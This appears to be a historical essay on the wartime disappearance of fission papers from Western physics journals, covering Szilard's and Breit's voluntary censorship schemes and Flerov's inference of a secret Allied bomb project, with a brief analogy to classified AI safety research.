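# The disappearance of fission papers from journals as a signal of secret Allied work

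## Fission research and physics journals before the papers stopped

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet nuclear physicist then serving as an air force lieutenant, noticed that papers on uranium fission had vanished from Western journals. He concluded that physicists abroad were secretly building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build one too. The surviving documents support only part of the account often given in popular histories, that the effort to keep the bomb project secret is what revealed it.

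The same problem could arise with AI safety research, which covers making AI systems behave as intended, testing them for dangers and preventing their misuse. If a government classified this work, a rival state or laboratory that had been reading the papers would see them stop and might conclude that somebody had found something important. How far to trust that conclusion depends on what had been published before and what else could have made it stop, both of which can be checked for fission.

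### Fission and the chain reaction

Late in 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons, the uncharged particles found in atomic nuclei, and seemed to get much lighter elements from the middle of the periodic table, which nuclear physics had given them no reason to expect. Hahn wrote to Lise Meitner, a physicist and former colleague who had fled to Sweden, and over Christmas she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out an explanation. They pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid. An incoming neutron adds energy and can stretch the drop. The positive charges at its two ends then repel each other, and the drop splits in two. Frisch named the process "fission", after the biological term for cell division.

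In *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*, Meitner and Frisch (1939) estimated that the two halves of a split uranium nucleus fly apart with about 200 million electronvolts of energy. The most energetic chemical reactions involve a few electronvolts, and ordinary radioactive decay a few million, according to *Nuclear Fission*, a history of how people reacted to the discovery (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986).

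One splitting nucleus is still far too small to run or destroy anything. What physicists wanted to know next was whether fission also released neutrons, because those neutrons could split further nuclei, which would release more neutrons, and so on. This is a chain reaction, and the arithmetic behind it is short. Let ν be the average number of neutrons released per fission, and p the fraction of them that go on to cause another fission. Each fission then leads to

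k = ν × p

further fissions. If k is below 1 the reaction dies out. At exactly 1 it runs steadily, as in a reactor, and above 1 it grows. With k at 2, about eighty doublings would split every nucleus in half a kilogram of uranium. The German physicist Siegfried Flügge calculated in 1939 that a large enough mass of uranium would react completely in under a ten-thousandth of a second.

Whether a chain reaction was possible therefore depended on ν. Some neutrons always escape or end up in nuclei that do not split, so p is always less than 1, and one neutron per fission could not sustain a chain. If each fission releases two neutrons, half of them must cause another fission, but if it releases 3.5, fewer than a third need to. In the spring of 1939 a group at Columbia University in New York estimated about two, which made a chain look barely possible. A group in Paris under Frédéric Joliot estimated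 between three and four, and this was the estimate that alarmed people. The true figure is about 2.5, as the historian Spencer Weart notes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), so 40 percent of the neutrons must cause another fission.

The 40 percent is hard to reach in natural uranium, which is mainly a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the same element whose nuclei differ in weight. Uranium-235, only 0.7 percent of the mixture, splits readily when a slow neutron hits it. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which splits only when hit by fast neutrons and tends to absorb slower ones without splitting. The Danish theorist Niels Bohr proposed in February 1939 that uranium-235 was responsible for slow-neutron fission, and experiments confirmed it a year later.

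One way around the difficulty is to use a moderator, a material made of light atoms that slows neutrons down. Fission releases fast neutrons. If they slow down by bouncing off light nuclei, away from the uranium, more of them get past the energies at which uranium-238 absorbs them and arrive slow enough to split uranium-235. A good moderator must also absorb very few neutrons. The candidates were ordinary water, heavy water (which contains a heavier isotope of hydrogen) and graphite, a form of carbon.

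Neutrons also escape through the surface of the uranium, and a small lump has a lot of surface for its volume. The critical mass is the smallest amount in which enough neutrons stay inside to sustain the chain reaction. In 1939 most physicists who thought about a bomb imagined tons of natural uranium, which would not have worked. Extracting the uranium-235 looked hopeless, since the two isotopes are almost identical chemically and differ by only about one percent in mass. Bohr told colleagues at Princeton that April, "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb." A year later Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, by then both in Birmingham, calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough.

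Plutonium offered a second route. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which decays with a half-life of about 23 minutes into a new element, neptunium. Neptunium in turn decays into plutonium. Like uranium-235, plutonium splits under slow neutrons. Because it is a different element from uranium, chemists can separate the two by more or less conventional means. A reactor running on natural uranium would therefore produce bomb material.

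Someone who had read every journal up to the end of 1939 could have known that a chain reaction was probably possible, but would not have found a practical way to turn one into a weapon. Physicists worked out the plutonium route, the low neutron absorption of carbon and the small critical mass of uranium-235 only in 1940, and by then they were starting to keep such results out of print.

### How results travelled in 1939

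Hahn and Strassmann published in January 1939 in *Die Naturwissenschaften*, a German journal. Meitner and Frisch sent their interpretation, along with Frisch's experimental confirmation, to the British weekly *Nature*. The news spread faster than either journal. Bohr, who had heard it from Frisch, sailed for the United States on 7 January intending to keep quiet until the papers were out, but the news slipped out at a Princeton journal club on the 16th. Physicists at Columbia confirmed fission on the 25th. Bohr and the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi discussed it at a conference in Washington the next day, and a Washington newspaper put it on the front page two days later. In Berkeley, Luis Alvarez read the story in the *San Francisco Chronicle* during a haircut and left before the barber had finished. By the next day, he and a colleague had seen the effect on an oscilloscope.

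Physicists relied on short letters in journals, chiefly *Nature* and the American *Physical Review*, for the details. These letters were published quickly even by present standards. Badash and colleagues describe Berkeley physicists writing and telegraphing the editor of the *Physical Review* to ask for rapid publication, which meant within about two weeks. The Paris group sent *Nature* its estimate of neutrons per fission on 7 April 1939, and the letter appeared on 22 April.

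The response to one letter, published on 22 April in a weekly journal that any university library could subscribe to, shows how closely people were reading. On the 24th, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, two physical chemists in Hamburg, wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of an explosive. On the 26th, a British minister asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain all the Belgian uranium they could. On the 29th, officials and scientists met in Germany and decided to secure the country's uranium stocks.

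Soviet physicists read the same journals. *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* (Dyakov and Gurevich, 2013), a history of the Leningrad Physical-Technical Institute's part in the Soviet atomic project, reports that Soviet physicists learned of fission from foreign journals in February 1939. Badash and colleagues write that the Soviet physicists also reacted to the Paris results, and repeat a story that the Moscow theorist Igor Tamm told students a bomb could now destroy a city out to a radius of perhaps ten kilometres. Weart says, more cautiously, that the French work may have helped to start Soviet nuclear energy research.

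Many American physicists first heard of fission from Bohr, from one another or from a newspaper, and read the papers only afterwards. The Leningrad physicists learned of it from the journals. When the journals stopped printing fission papers, they had fewer people to ask about it than the Americans did, and probably more reason to notice.

### The number of fission papers

The disappearance of fission papers is noticeable only by comparison with how many journals published before, and the papers from 1939 can be counted. The Princeton physicist Louis Turner (1940) reviewed the whole subject in the January 1940 issue of *Reviews of Modern Physics*. His reference list, reproduced in JF Ptak Science Books' *Louis Turner's Review of Published Work on Nuclear Fission, 1934-1940* (2013), has 133 entries, 104 of them from 1939. A few entries include several papers, and counting each paper separately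 gives 109 for the year, or a little over two a week.

*Nature*, the *Physical Review* and the French *Comptes rendus* each began a new volume at midyear, so a paper's volume number shows roughly when it came out.

| Journal | Papers in 1939 | January–June volume | July–December volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Physical Review* (US) | 42 | 31 | 11 |
| *Nature* (Britain) | 26 | 20 | 6 |
| *Comptes rendus* (France) | 20 | 17 | 3 |
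| *Die Naturwissenschaften* (Germany) | 14 | one volume for the year | |
| Other journals | 7 | not split | |

In the three journals whose papers can be split by half-year, 68 of the 88 papers appeared in the first half of 1939. The war, which began in September, explains part of the later drop. Badash and colleagues write that it reduced publication on fission in the closing months of the year, and that American physicists could see that the Germans seemed to be restricting such articles. The count in the *Physical Review* also fell by almost two thirds, but the war cannot be the main reason for that decline. The United States was neutral, and Weart finds that publication there was "scarcely impeded" at this stage.

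Some of that fall may be an artefact, because Turner had to finish writing before the last issues of the year were out. A good deal of it probably came from the normal course of research after a discovery. In the first weeks a dozen laboratories could repeat the basic experiment with equipment they already had, and each repetition was worth publishing as a letter. Later questions took months to answer and produced fewer papers. The American count therefore fell sharply in 1939 for reasons that had little to do with secrecy. Such a fall is weak evidence of secret work, but the complete disappearance of a subject that had been producing a paper every few days is much harder to explain in the same way.

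Turner's list also contains no paper from a Soviet journal. Soviet authors appear only where they published abroad, as the theorist Yakov Frenkel did in the *Physical Review* and the chemist Vitaly Khlopin, with two co-authors, in *Nature*. Timing explains some of this, since an important early Soviet paper on chain reactions came out only in the final 1939 issue of its journal. But Western physicists also seem to have read Soviet journals much less closely than Soviet physicists read theirs. Years later Melville Ruggles and Arnold Kramish, analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute working for the Air Force, reconstructed the prewar Soviet work largely from journals in the Library of Congress. The journals had been sitting there almost undisturbed, according to Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*. Ruggles and Kramish judged from the papers of 1939 and 1940 that Soviet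 nuclear physics had been as advanced as any country's.

### The Soviet physicists

Igor Kurchatov led nuclear research at the Leningrad Physical-Technical Institute and later became scientific head of the Soviet bomb project. In 1940 Flerov, one of his younger researchers, and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split on their own, without a neutron to set them off. They repeated the measurement at night in a Moscow metro station to rule out cosmic rays. At the nearby Institute of Chemical Physics, Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich worked out the conditions for a chain reaction in uranium. They did this in the evenings, outside their official duties, because Khariton's job was running an explosives laboratory. Khlopin chaired the Uranium Commission, which the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up in July 1940 to coordinate this research (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and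 Yatsishina, 2025, *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*).

Soviet physicists had made considerable progress using open literature and their own calculations. At a conference in November 1940, Kurchatov described two routes to a chain reaction: natural uranium with heavy water as the moderator, or uranium enriched in uranium-235 with ordinary water or possibly another light material such as carbon. He relied mainly on Zeldovich and Khariton's work, which they had published openly in Soviet journals.

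They also knew the foreign literature very well. Dyakov and Gurevich checked the references in Zeldovich and Khariton's review of uranium fission and found almost every major paper that prominent nuclear physicists had published by then. The two names missing were Kurchatov and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the Soviet and American bomb projects.

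## How fission papers were withheld from Western journals

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, began the campaign to keep fission results out of print after news of the discovery reached him in New York in January 1939. He had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, when he was a refugee in England and nobody knew of an element that could sustain one. Weart recounts that Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that results in this dangerous area should go only to nuclear physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists were unenthusiastic because they suspected he wanted to make money from the patent and thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

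Szilard proposed voluntary censorship, in which scientists and editors agree to withhold papers without being legally required to. American physicists adopted it five years later, after one failed attempt.

### The attempt of spring 1939

At Columbia, Szilard first tried to persuade Enrico Fermi, who answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi doubted that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction and wanted to play down the possibility, while Szilard wanted to assume a chain reaction would work and take precautions.

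Late in January a secretary at Columbia mistakenly opened a telegram to the physicist George Placzek from Hans Halban, who worked with Frédéric Joliot in Paris. Szilard remembered the text as "JOLIOT'S EXPERIMENTS SECRET." He could think of only one kind of experiment important enough to keep secret, and concluded that Joliot was working on fission. He was right, but the telegram was poor evidence because it may have been about something else. Weart finds that Joliot began his fission experiments only in late January, after Placzek had left Paris, and that it is unclear what Halban and Placzek were discussing. Szilard had taken somebody else's secrecy as a sign of fission work three years before Flerov did.

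On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that fission might make a chain reaction possible, and perhaps very dangerous bombs. He said that some physicists in New York were wondering whether to stop publication, and that he would send a cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He mentioned that he was working on fission and asked for help for another Italian refugee, but did not bring up secrecy. After weeks without a cable, Joliot, Halban and their colleague Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and on 16 March *Nature* printed their finding that fission releases neutrons.

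The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on the day the French note appeared and the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, talked Fermi into asking the journal to hold the papers. Fermi disliked the idea but said he would go along with the majority.

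Then they learned of the French note, and Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which was what mattered. He also thought that Joliot would have to stop publishing too if the Americans kept withholding their papers, because they could read his results but he could not read theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the Columbia group's affairs.

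While Pegram thought it over, Szilard's friends went ahead. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré who knew Halban well, signed a cable to him on 31 March. It set out a scheme in which physicists would still send papers to journals, but the journals would hold them until everyone was sure that printing them would do no harm. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately in the meantime.

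Scientists submitted the papers to journals to protect their priority. Credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first, and the usual proof is the date on which a journal receives the paper. If the journal recorded that date but held the paper back, the author could stay silent without losing credit to someone else.

Support came quickly. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, two leading British physicists, promised to help and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion and thought that military experts would learn of anything important anyway. He still drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to check with him before publishing, though he apparently did not post it at once. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to hold back future papers, and John Tate, editor of the *Physical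 Review*, also joined. Tate saw nearly every important American physics paper, so he could put anyone who wrote about fission neutrons in touch with the others.

### Joliot's refusal

Joliot first replied, on about 5 April, that the proposal was reasonable but too late. He had learned that Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press in February that Richard Roberts's group at the Carnegie Institution had seen neutrons coming from uranium. These were a different kind of neutron, which the fragments of a split nucleus give off some seconds later, in numbers too small to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard cabled back that Roberts's result was harmless and asked whether the French would now wait. Joliot answered on 7 April: "QUESTION STUDIED MY OPINION IS TO PUBLISH NOW."

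The press story had some influence. Weart thinks the French had probably seen a second Science Service release, which wrongly described their discovery as a confirmation of Roberts's. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project published in August 1945, Smyth gives a slightly different cause, a single letter in the *Physical Review* submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Roberts's group had also published there, so both accounts may refer to the same work. Smyth also lists Fermi among the physicists who pushed for secrecy, which is hard to reconcile with Fermi's arguments in 1939.

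The French team later recalled several other reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle. He and his colleagues also did not believe everyone would keep to such a pact, since as far as they knew its only backers were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them. If they waited and others published, they would lose the credit and perhaps the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they considered much closer than a bomb. They also expected privately circulated manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

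Most of this was sensible given what Joliot knew. The scheme protected an author's priority only among participants, and a single laboratory could undermine it for the rest by continuing to publish. Pegram decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia group released its papers. The *Physical Review* had scheduled the letter by Szilard and Walter Zinn for 1 April but printed it on 15 April, so two months of letters and cables had delayed its publication by two weeks.

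The French estimate of neutrons per fission appeared in *Nature* on 22 April. Harteck and Groth went to their government about it, and so did other physical scientists. In Britain, the physicist George Thomson decided to warn the government and began his own experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote independently to the Reich Ministry of Education.

Weart judges that Szilard's effort came "within an inch of success", which may be generous. The *Nature* note of 16 March had already reported that fission released neutrons, and the next step was obvious to anyone interested in chain reactions. But that measurement was difficult, and only the Paris and Columbia groups had been attempting the experiment that led up to it. If both had kept quiet, governments might have heard about the possibility of a chain reaction some months later than they did, but the arrangement seems unlikely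 to have kept it from them for years.

### Silence in the countries at war

Szilard had failed to arrange for physicists to withhold fission papers, but after war began in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain withheld papers on fission and anything else of even remote military interest. American and Soviet scientists continued to publish. A physicist who compared journals that winter could have attributed the difference to the war.

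In the United States, authors still decided for themselves whether to hold back a paper. Szilard had helped bring about a government committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, and hoped that it would take up secrecy. He suggested to Briggs that young physicists who stopped publishing might receive a salary supplement, because they would be giving up their means of building a reputation, but nothing came of it. At a meeting in late April 1940, Admiral Harold Bowen suggested that the scientists might censor themselves as they thought necessary.

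### The papers held back in early 1940

Szilard had begun by withholding his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a long paper with calculations for a uranium-carbon reactor, concluding that there was a strong possibility of making one work. He asked the editors not to print it until he released it. The publications manager agreed to keep the manuscript in the New York office, and in April Tate accepted the paper and asked him to shorten it. This was the 1939 scheme applied to a single author. When Szilard found an error on one page, he mailed himself a photocopy of the corrected version so that the postmark would prove when he had written it.

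On 23 May Szilard told Tate that Briggs, as chairman of a committee with members from government departments, had asked him to delay publication further. By then the government was at least requesting delays, though not ordering them. In the same letter Szilard predicted that more such papers would arrive as research intensified, some with a request for delay and some without, and that this would raise questions of principle.

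The most valuable result withheld that spring may have been carbon's absorption cross section, which expresses how likely a carbon nucleus is to absorb a passing neutron. Carbon looked like the practical moderator for a natural-uranium reactor, provided that it absorbed almost no neutrons. Fermi and Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, measured the cross section and found it extremely small. By 15 May the news had reached President Roosevelt's aide, General Edwin Watson, in a letter that Smyth cites.

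Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. This time Pegram took Szilard's side and asked Fermi to keep it secret. Szilard had also persuaded Anderson to withhold his doctoral thesis, already in proof, on how uranium absorbs neutrons.

German physicists measured carbon later in 1940 and wrongly found that it absorbed many neutrons. They gave up on it and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. It is plausible that publication would have led the Germans to find their error, since a physicist whose result disagreed badly with Fermi's would have looked for the mistake. The effect on the war is much less certain, because even with a working reactor the Germans would still have been a long way from a bomb.

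The silence also misled friendly physicists. The French group had committed itself to heavy water, escaped to England when France fell, and persuaded the British to prefer heavy water too. Soviet physicists did not at first consider carbon seriously either, and Kurchatov mentioned it only in passing in his survey that November.

In late May Louis Turner, the Princeton physicist who had reviewed the fission literature in January, sent Szilard a short paper called "Atomic Energy from U238". It described how uranium-238 in a reactor could turn into a new element, now called plutonium, that should be fissionable. Turner thought this was "wild enough speculation so that it could do no possible harm", but he left the judgement to others. Szilard replied that his own reactor paper was secret, implying that an official effort was under way, and Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing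 his paper.

Three weeks later the journal published half of Turner's idea anyway. In its 15 June issue, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, at Berkeley, reported that uranium bombarded with neutrons produces neptunium, which decays into plutonium. They were studying elements heavier than uranium and, according to Weart, had not connected the work with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

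The mistake showed the limits of letting each author decide whether to withhold a paper. McMillan and Abelson could not have recognised their letter as sensitive without knowing Turner's unpublished argument. Someone who had seen both papers needed to read new ones before they were printed.

### Breit's committee

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised the withholding of fission papers. He had known the Hungarian émigrés Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner for years, and long conversations with them had convinced him that secrecy was necessary. He had recently joined the physical sciences division of the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences, and at a meeting there he proposed a committee to control publication.

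Smyth dates the proposal to April 1940 and Weart to around the beginning of June. Breit might have raised the idea in April and written to the editors in June, although Weart says he wrote to them immediately after speaking. No system seems to have been working by late May, when Szilard was still promising Tate that he would consult colleagues about what to do, and was asking the chemist Harold Urey to set up a committee.

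The Reference Committee, as the council called it, covered every field of possible military interest. Luther Eisenhart chaired it, and Breit ran its first subcommittee, on uranium fission. A paper went through these steps:

1. An author submitted it to a journal in the ordinary way.
2. If the editor doubted that it was safe to publish, he sent a copy to Breit, directly or through Eisenhart.
3. Breit usually posted it to all the members of his subcommittee for comment.
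4. He told the editor what they had decided. The journal printed a paper they considered innocuous, and held one they considered sensitive.

Breit also planned to circulate sensitive papers privately to a small number of researchers. He told editors that he expected to publish everything eventually, with the original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The American Physical Society mentions a surviving example of the kind of work the committee did, a referees' report recommending that a journal delay a fission paper by Placzek, whose telegram had gone astray.

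The editors agreed, with some skepticism. As German troops pursued what was left of the French army, Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis".

Weart describes this as censorship without any government participation, which is right in the legal sense, because no statute required an editor to send Breit anything or an author to accept the result. But most of the people deciding which fission papers the public could read also advised the government on how to use fission. Smyth lists the subcommittee's members as Breit, Jesse Beams, Briggs, Pegram, Urey and Wigner. All except Wigner also sat on the government's own uranium committee after its reorganisation that summer, and Breit frequently consulted Wigner on its behalf.

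This gave the reviewers the knowledge that McMillan and Abelson had lacked. It also meant that their decisions about what to print followed the state of the secret work quite closely, at least for the papers that reached them.

Weart writes that within a few weeks Breit had "imposed total censorship on American fission research". This must mean total control over what appeared, since the committee passed some papers as harmless. A reader abroad would still have come across an occasional fission paper after June 1940. TIME reported after the war that American physicists at a meeting in Chicago could discuss fission openly for the first time since 1940.

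### How many papers, and whether anyone foresaw the gap

The best figure for the number of withheld papers comes from Tate, who in March 1946 listed 18 letters and articles on nuclear physics that their authors had voluntarily held back, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published After World War II* (2024). The true total was probably higher, because the list covered only what Tate was then sending to the printer. Szilard was still trying to get his reactor paper cleared that August, and said the Army had asked him not to publish it for the time being.

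The *Physical Review* had carried 42 fission papers in 1939 alone, so the eighteen papers withheld over several years cannot account for most of the drop. Many of the missing papers were never written. Smyth writes that referrals to Breit soon fell almost to nothing because so many physicists had moved into war work.

Weart reports that Fermi thought secrecy violated scientific morality, others at Columbia called it futile, and the French worried about credit, money and leaks. Weart does not record anyone objecting that foreign physicists would notice if the papers stopped, though someone may have done so in a letter he did not quote. There was little reason to raise this objection in 1939, because the plan covered only a few results about neutrons and other fission research would still have been published. By the summer of 1940, the plan covered all fission research.

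These physicists could have anticipated that withholding papers might itself reveal something. Szilard had drawn conclusions from Joliot's apparent secrecy, and late in 1939 American physicists could see that German fission papers seemed to be under restriction. But the people designing the American system were thinking about what a German reader could learn from a paper, and they seem to have thought much less about what somebody could learn from its absence.

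### A public censorship

The American press reported that American science was under censorship, so foreign readers did not have to infer it. In an undated wartime item, TIME reported that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of all US scientific publications. Atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, and so little new, open research was left that the *Physical Review* was coming out once a month instead of twice.

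TIME's longer article, *Hush Hushed* (1942), appeared on 11 May 1942, as the reprint by Summers (1942) in *Wartime Censorship of Press and Radio* confirms. *Hush Hushed* reported that technical journals had shrunk by as much as half and would shrink further, because much of what they were printing was a year old. Physicists had read 50 papers at a recent American Physical Society meeting instead of the usual 150 or more. Nearly three in four physicists were working on military problems, up from one in four a year before. FBI agents were loitering on the University of Chicago campus, where scientists filed their research in code. Fermi's first reactor would start up there that December. The article also told readers that great discoveries were accumulating in secret.

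The article was wrong about atomic research. *TIME* reported that it had stopped, and Edward Condon, a physicist at Westinghouse, said that the only cyclotrons (particle accelerators) still running were making radioactive materials for medical research. Smyth lists Condon as a member of the government's uranium section after its expansion in 1941, so he was well placed to know that work on uranium was growing. He may have been trying to mislead, or just giving a reporter a safe answer.

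A reader of *TIME* could therefore have found a good explanation for the thin journals that didn't involve a bomb project. Physicists were busy with the war, and censorship covered every field that might have military uses. Flerov made a narrower inference from the absence of uranium papers in particular.

Censors elsewhere were just as open about their omissions. The Office of Censorship, a government agency that began work in January 1942, issued voluntary codes to newspapers and broadcasters. In its annual report that March, the United States Steel Corporation listed steel output for 1941 as "00,000" and explained in a footnote that the office had suggested omitting the figure. The office still had no legal power to stop publication, but from 1943 it also asked American periodicals to avoid details about atomic energy and "atom smashing", as Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*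 describes.

### The plutonium papers in 1946

Breit had promised authors that their papers would appear eventually. On 5 March 1946, Tate sent his 18 withheld papers for publication and wrote to Condon, by then president of the American Physical Society, giving him the chance to stop them. Condon replied three weeks later that further delay would only harm research, but that with so much "spy scare hysteria" about, they should check in every possible way.

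Tate then asked Richard Tolman, who had just stepped down as chairman of the Manhattan Project's declassification committee. Tolman answered on 4 April that a withheld article belonged to its author, and that neither author nor editor had any legal duty to consult anyone. He added that a prudent editor would still take advice, because something in the papers might conflict with the Espionage Act, and he recommended John Ruhoff, who was in charge of declassification. The surviving correspondence does not show whether Tate contacted Ruhoff. Tate had already warned that it might be too late to stop the letters from being published, and he thought they contained nothing beyond what Smyth's history had already indicated.

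Many of the papers came out in the April 1946 issue, including two letters by Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues on the discovery of plutonium. The first, *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, 1946), describes bombarding uranium with deuterons, the nuclei of heavy hydrogen. This produced neptunium, some of which decayed into what the team suspected was a new element. The second letter, submitted in March 1941, confirmed it. McMillan's earlier letter on neptunium had caused the protests of June 1940. The journal printed the first plutonium letter with its original date of receipt, 28 January 1941, and a note that it had been "voluntarily withheld from publication until the end of the war".

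## What Flerov noticed and what he wrote to Stalin

In July 1940, while Breit's committee was getting started, the *Physical Review* printed a short note from Leningrad in which Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported discovering spontaneous fission, the splitting of uranium without being struck by a neutron. American physicists did not respond, and one of Kurchatov's assistants later described their silence as a sign that the Americans were working on a bomb.

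### The chamber that kept counting

Flerov and Petrzhak found spontaneous fission while working on a different problem. Kurchatov had asked them to measure how much energy a neutron needs to split natural uranium, as Petrzhak and Flerov (1978) recalled in *Spontaneous Fission of Heavy Nuclei*. This meant counting rare events, so they built an unusually sensitive ionization chamber, a gas-filled detector in which the two halves of a split nucleus knock electrons off the gas atoms and produce a pulse of current. Its plates had a total area of about 1,000 square centimetres and carried 30 to 50 times the usual amount of uranium.

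All that uranium also made the counting harder, because uranium constantly gives off alpha particles, which ionize the gas too. A single alpha particle makes a much smaller pulse than a fission fragment, but when several arrive almost together, their pulses add up and can be mistaken for a fission. The two physicists therefore needed an amplifier fast enough to separate the pulses.

When they took the neutron source away, the chamber went on registering about six pulses an hour. A chamber with the usual amount of uranium would have registered one pulse every five to eight hours, and a physicist could easily have blamed that on the electronics. Kurchatov told them that if this really was spontaneous fission, they should drop everything else and work on it.

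Niels Bohr and the American physicist John Wheeler had already pointed out that uranium might split by itself, but they estimated the half-life at around 10²² years. Willard Libby, at the University of California, had looked for the effect in 1939 without finding it, and concluded only that the half-life must be longer than 10¹⁴ years. Flerov and Petrzhak arrived at about 4 × 10¹⁶ years. At that rate, the splitting was too slow for Libby's method to detect, but about 250,000 times faster than Bohr and Wheeler had estimated.

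The two men then tested other explanations for the pulses. Plates without uranium gave no pulses in five hours. When they added a radioactive gas that emitted twice as many alpha particles as the uranium, the count did not rise, so overlapping alpha pulses were not the cause. The pulses also had the same spread of sizes as those from ordinary fission.

The remaining alternative explanation was cosmic rays, which quite a few critics favoured. On Kurchatov's advice, Flerov and Petrzhak moved the apparatus 50 metres underground, into the Moscow metro, where cosmic rays are about forty times weaker. The fission rate stayed the same. Kurchatov had planned the main control experiments but refused to put his name on the paper.

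### The missing reply

The note is on page 89 of volume 58 of the *Physical Review*, which began in July 1940. Eighteen months earlier, other laboratories had repeated a new fission result within days. By the autumn of 1940, an American who repeated the Leningrad measurement would have had to clear the result with Breit's committee before publishing it, and many of the people best able to repeat it were moving into war work.

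JF Ptak Science Books takes the story of the missing reply from *The Advisors*, a book by the American weapons physicist Herbert York. York was quoting Igor Golovin, Kurchatov's assistant and biographer, who took the lack of an American response as a sign of a bomb project. The story is therefore several steps removed from Flerov. In their 1978 article, Petrzhak and Flerov do not complain that nobody answered. They move from their work in the metro to the first confirmation they list, which the German physicist Heinz Pose obtained in 1943, and then say only that the war had turned their attention to questions of enormous importance to the state.

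This omission doesn't count for much against Golovin, since Soviet authors in 1978 could not write freely about how the bomb project began. It is quite plausible that Flerov noticed the lack of a reply. He was 27, and he had published a major discovery where the Americans would see it. But few laboratories had a chamber that could detect the effect, so even in peacetime a reply might have taken months. The missing reply could have made him curious, but he could not have concluded much from it until papers on the rest of the subject disappeared too.

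### The Kazan seminar

Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and fission research there mostly stopped. The Leningrad institutes moved east to Kazan. Flerov joined the forces that summer, and the air force sent him to train as an engineer for bombers. *Атомная эра: вклад Академии наук*, a history of the Academy of Sciences' part in the bomb project drawn from its archive, places him in Yoshkar-Ola, a town north-west of Kazan. He was finishing a course there late in 1941 when he got leave to go to Kazan and speak at his old institute's seminar about the military use of nuclear energy.

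The physicist Isai Gurevich remembered Flerov's talk as "very serious and well-grounded" and came away thinking that the uranium work should resume, according to *Georgy Flerov*, a short biography from the US National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. But the general response was cool, and the Academy's historians single out Abram Ioffe, the institute's director, as especially reserved.

Flerov was raising an idea these people had already considered. In October 1940 two physicists in Kharkov, Viktor Maslov and Vladimir Shpinel, had sent the defence commissariat a secret application for a patent on a uranium bomb. Their design would not have worked, and the reviewers, Khlopin among them, turned it down. In October 1941 Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the country's best-known physicists, told a public anti-fascist meeting in Moscow that atomic bombs were still doubtful but that the possibilities were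 probably great. Most of the leading specialists, including Kapitsa, thought any practical use was a long way off. They did not see how a country that was losing a war could spare the resources to work on it.

By the date writers usually give for the library visit, Flerov had already made the case for a bomb to his old institute, without success. This does not fit the popular version, in which he realises that a bomb is possible when he finds the fission papers gone from the journals.

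### The journals in the library

Writers usually place the visit in Voronezh, a city in southern Russia, in early 1942. The best-known account in English is in *Stalin and the Bomb*, by the historian David Holloway. As the physicist Rudolf Peierls summarized it in The New York Review of Books, Flerov had failed to convince either his colleagues or government officials, and became even more determined when he found that American journals were printing no new papers about nuclear physics, from which he concluded that there was a secret project.

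Other accounts differ on how Flerov came to be reading the journals. In Scientific Russia's *georgij flerov*, a short sketch on a Russian science news site, he comes across foreign journals by accident. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* attributes the find to a "quirk of fate". If Golovin was right about the missing reply, Flerov had a more ordinary reason to look, since he had published a discovery and would have wanted to know what other physicists made of it.

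The versions also differ on what had disappeared. Peierls wrote of nuclear physics in general, a much wider field than fission. The first Scientific Russia sketch adds that the physicists who had written about these problems had stopped publishing. If true, that detail would be important, because a physicist who leaves fission for another subject normally keeps publishing. But it may be a later embellishment.

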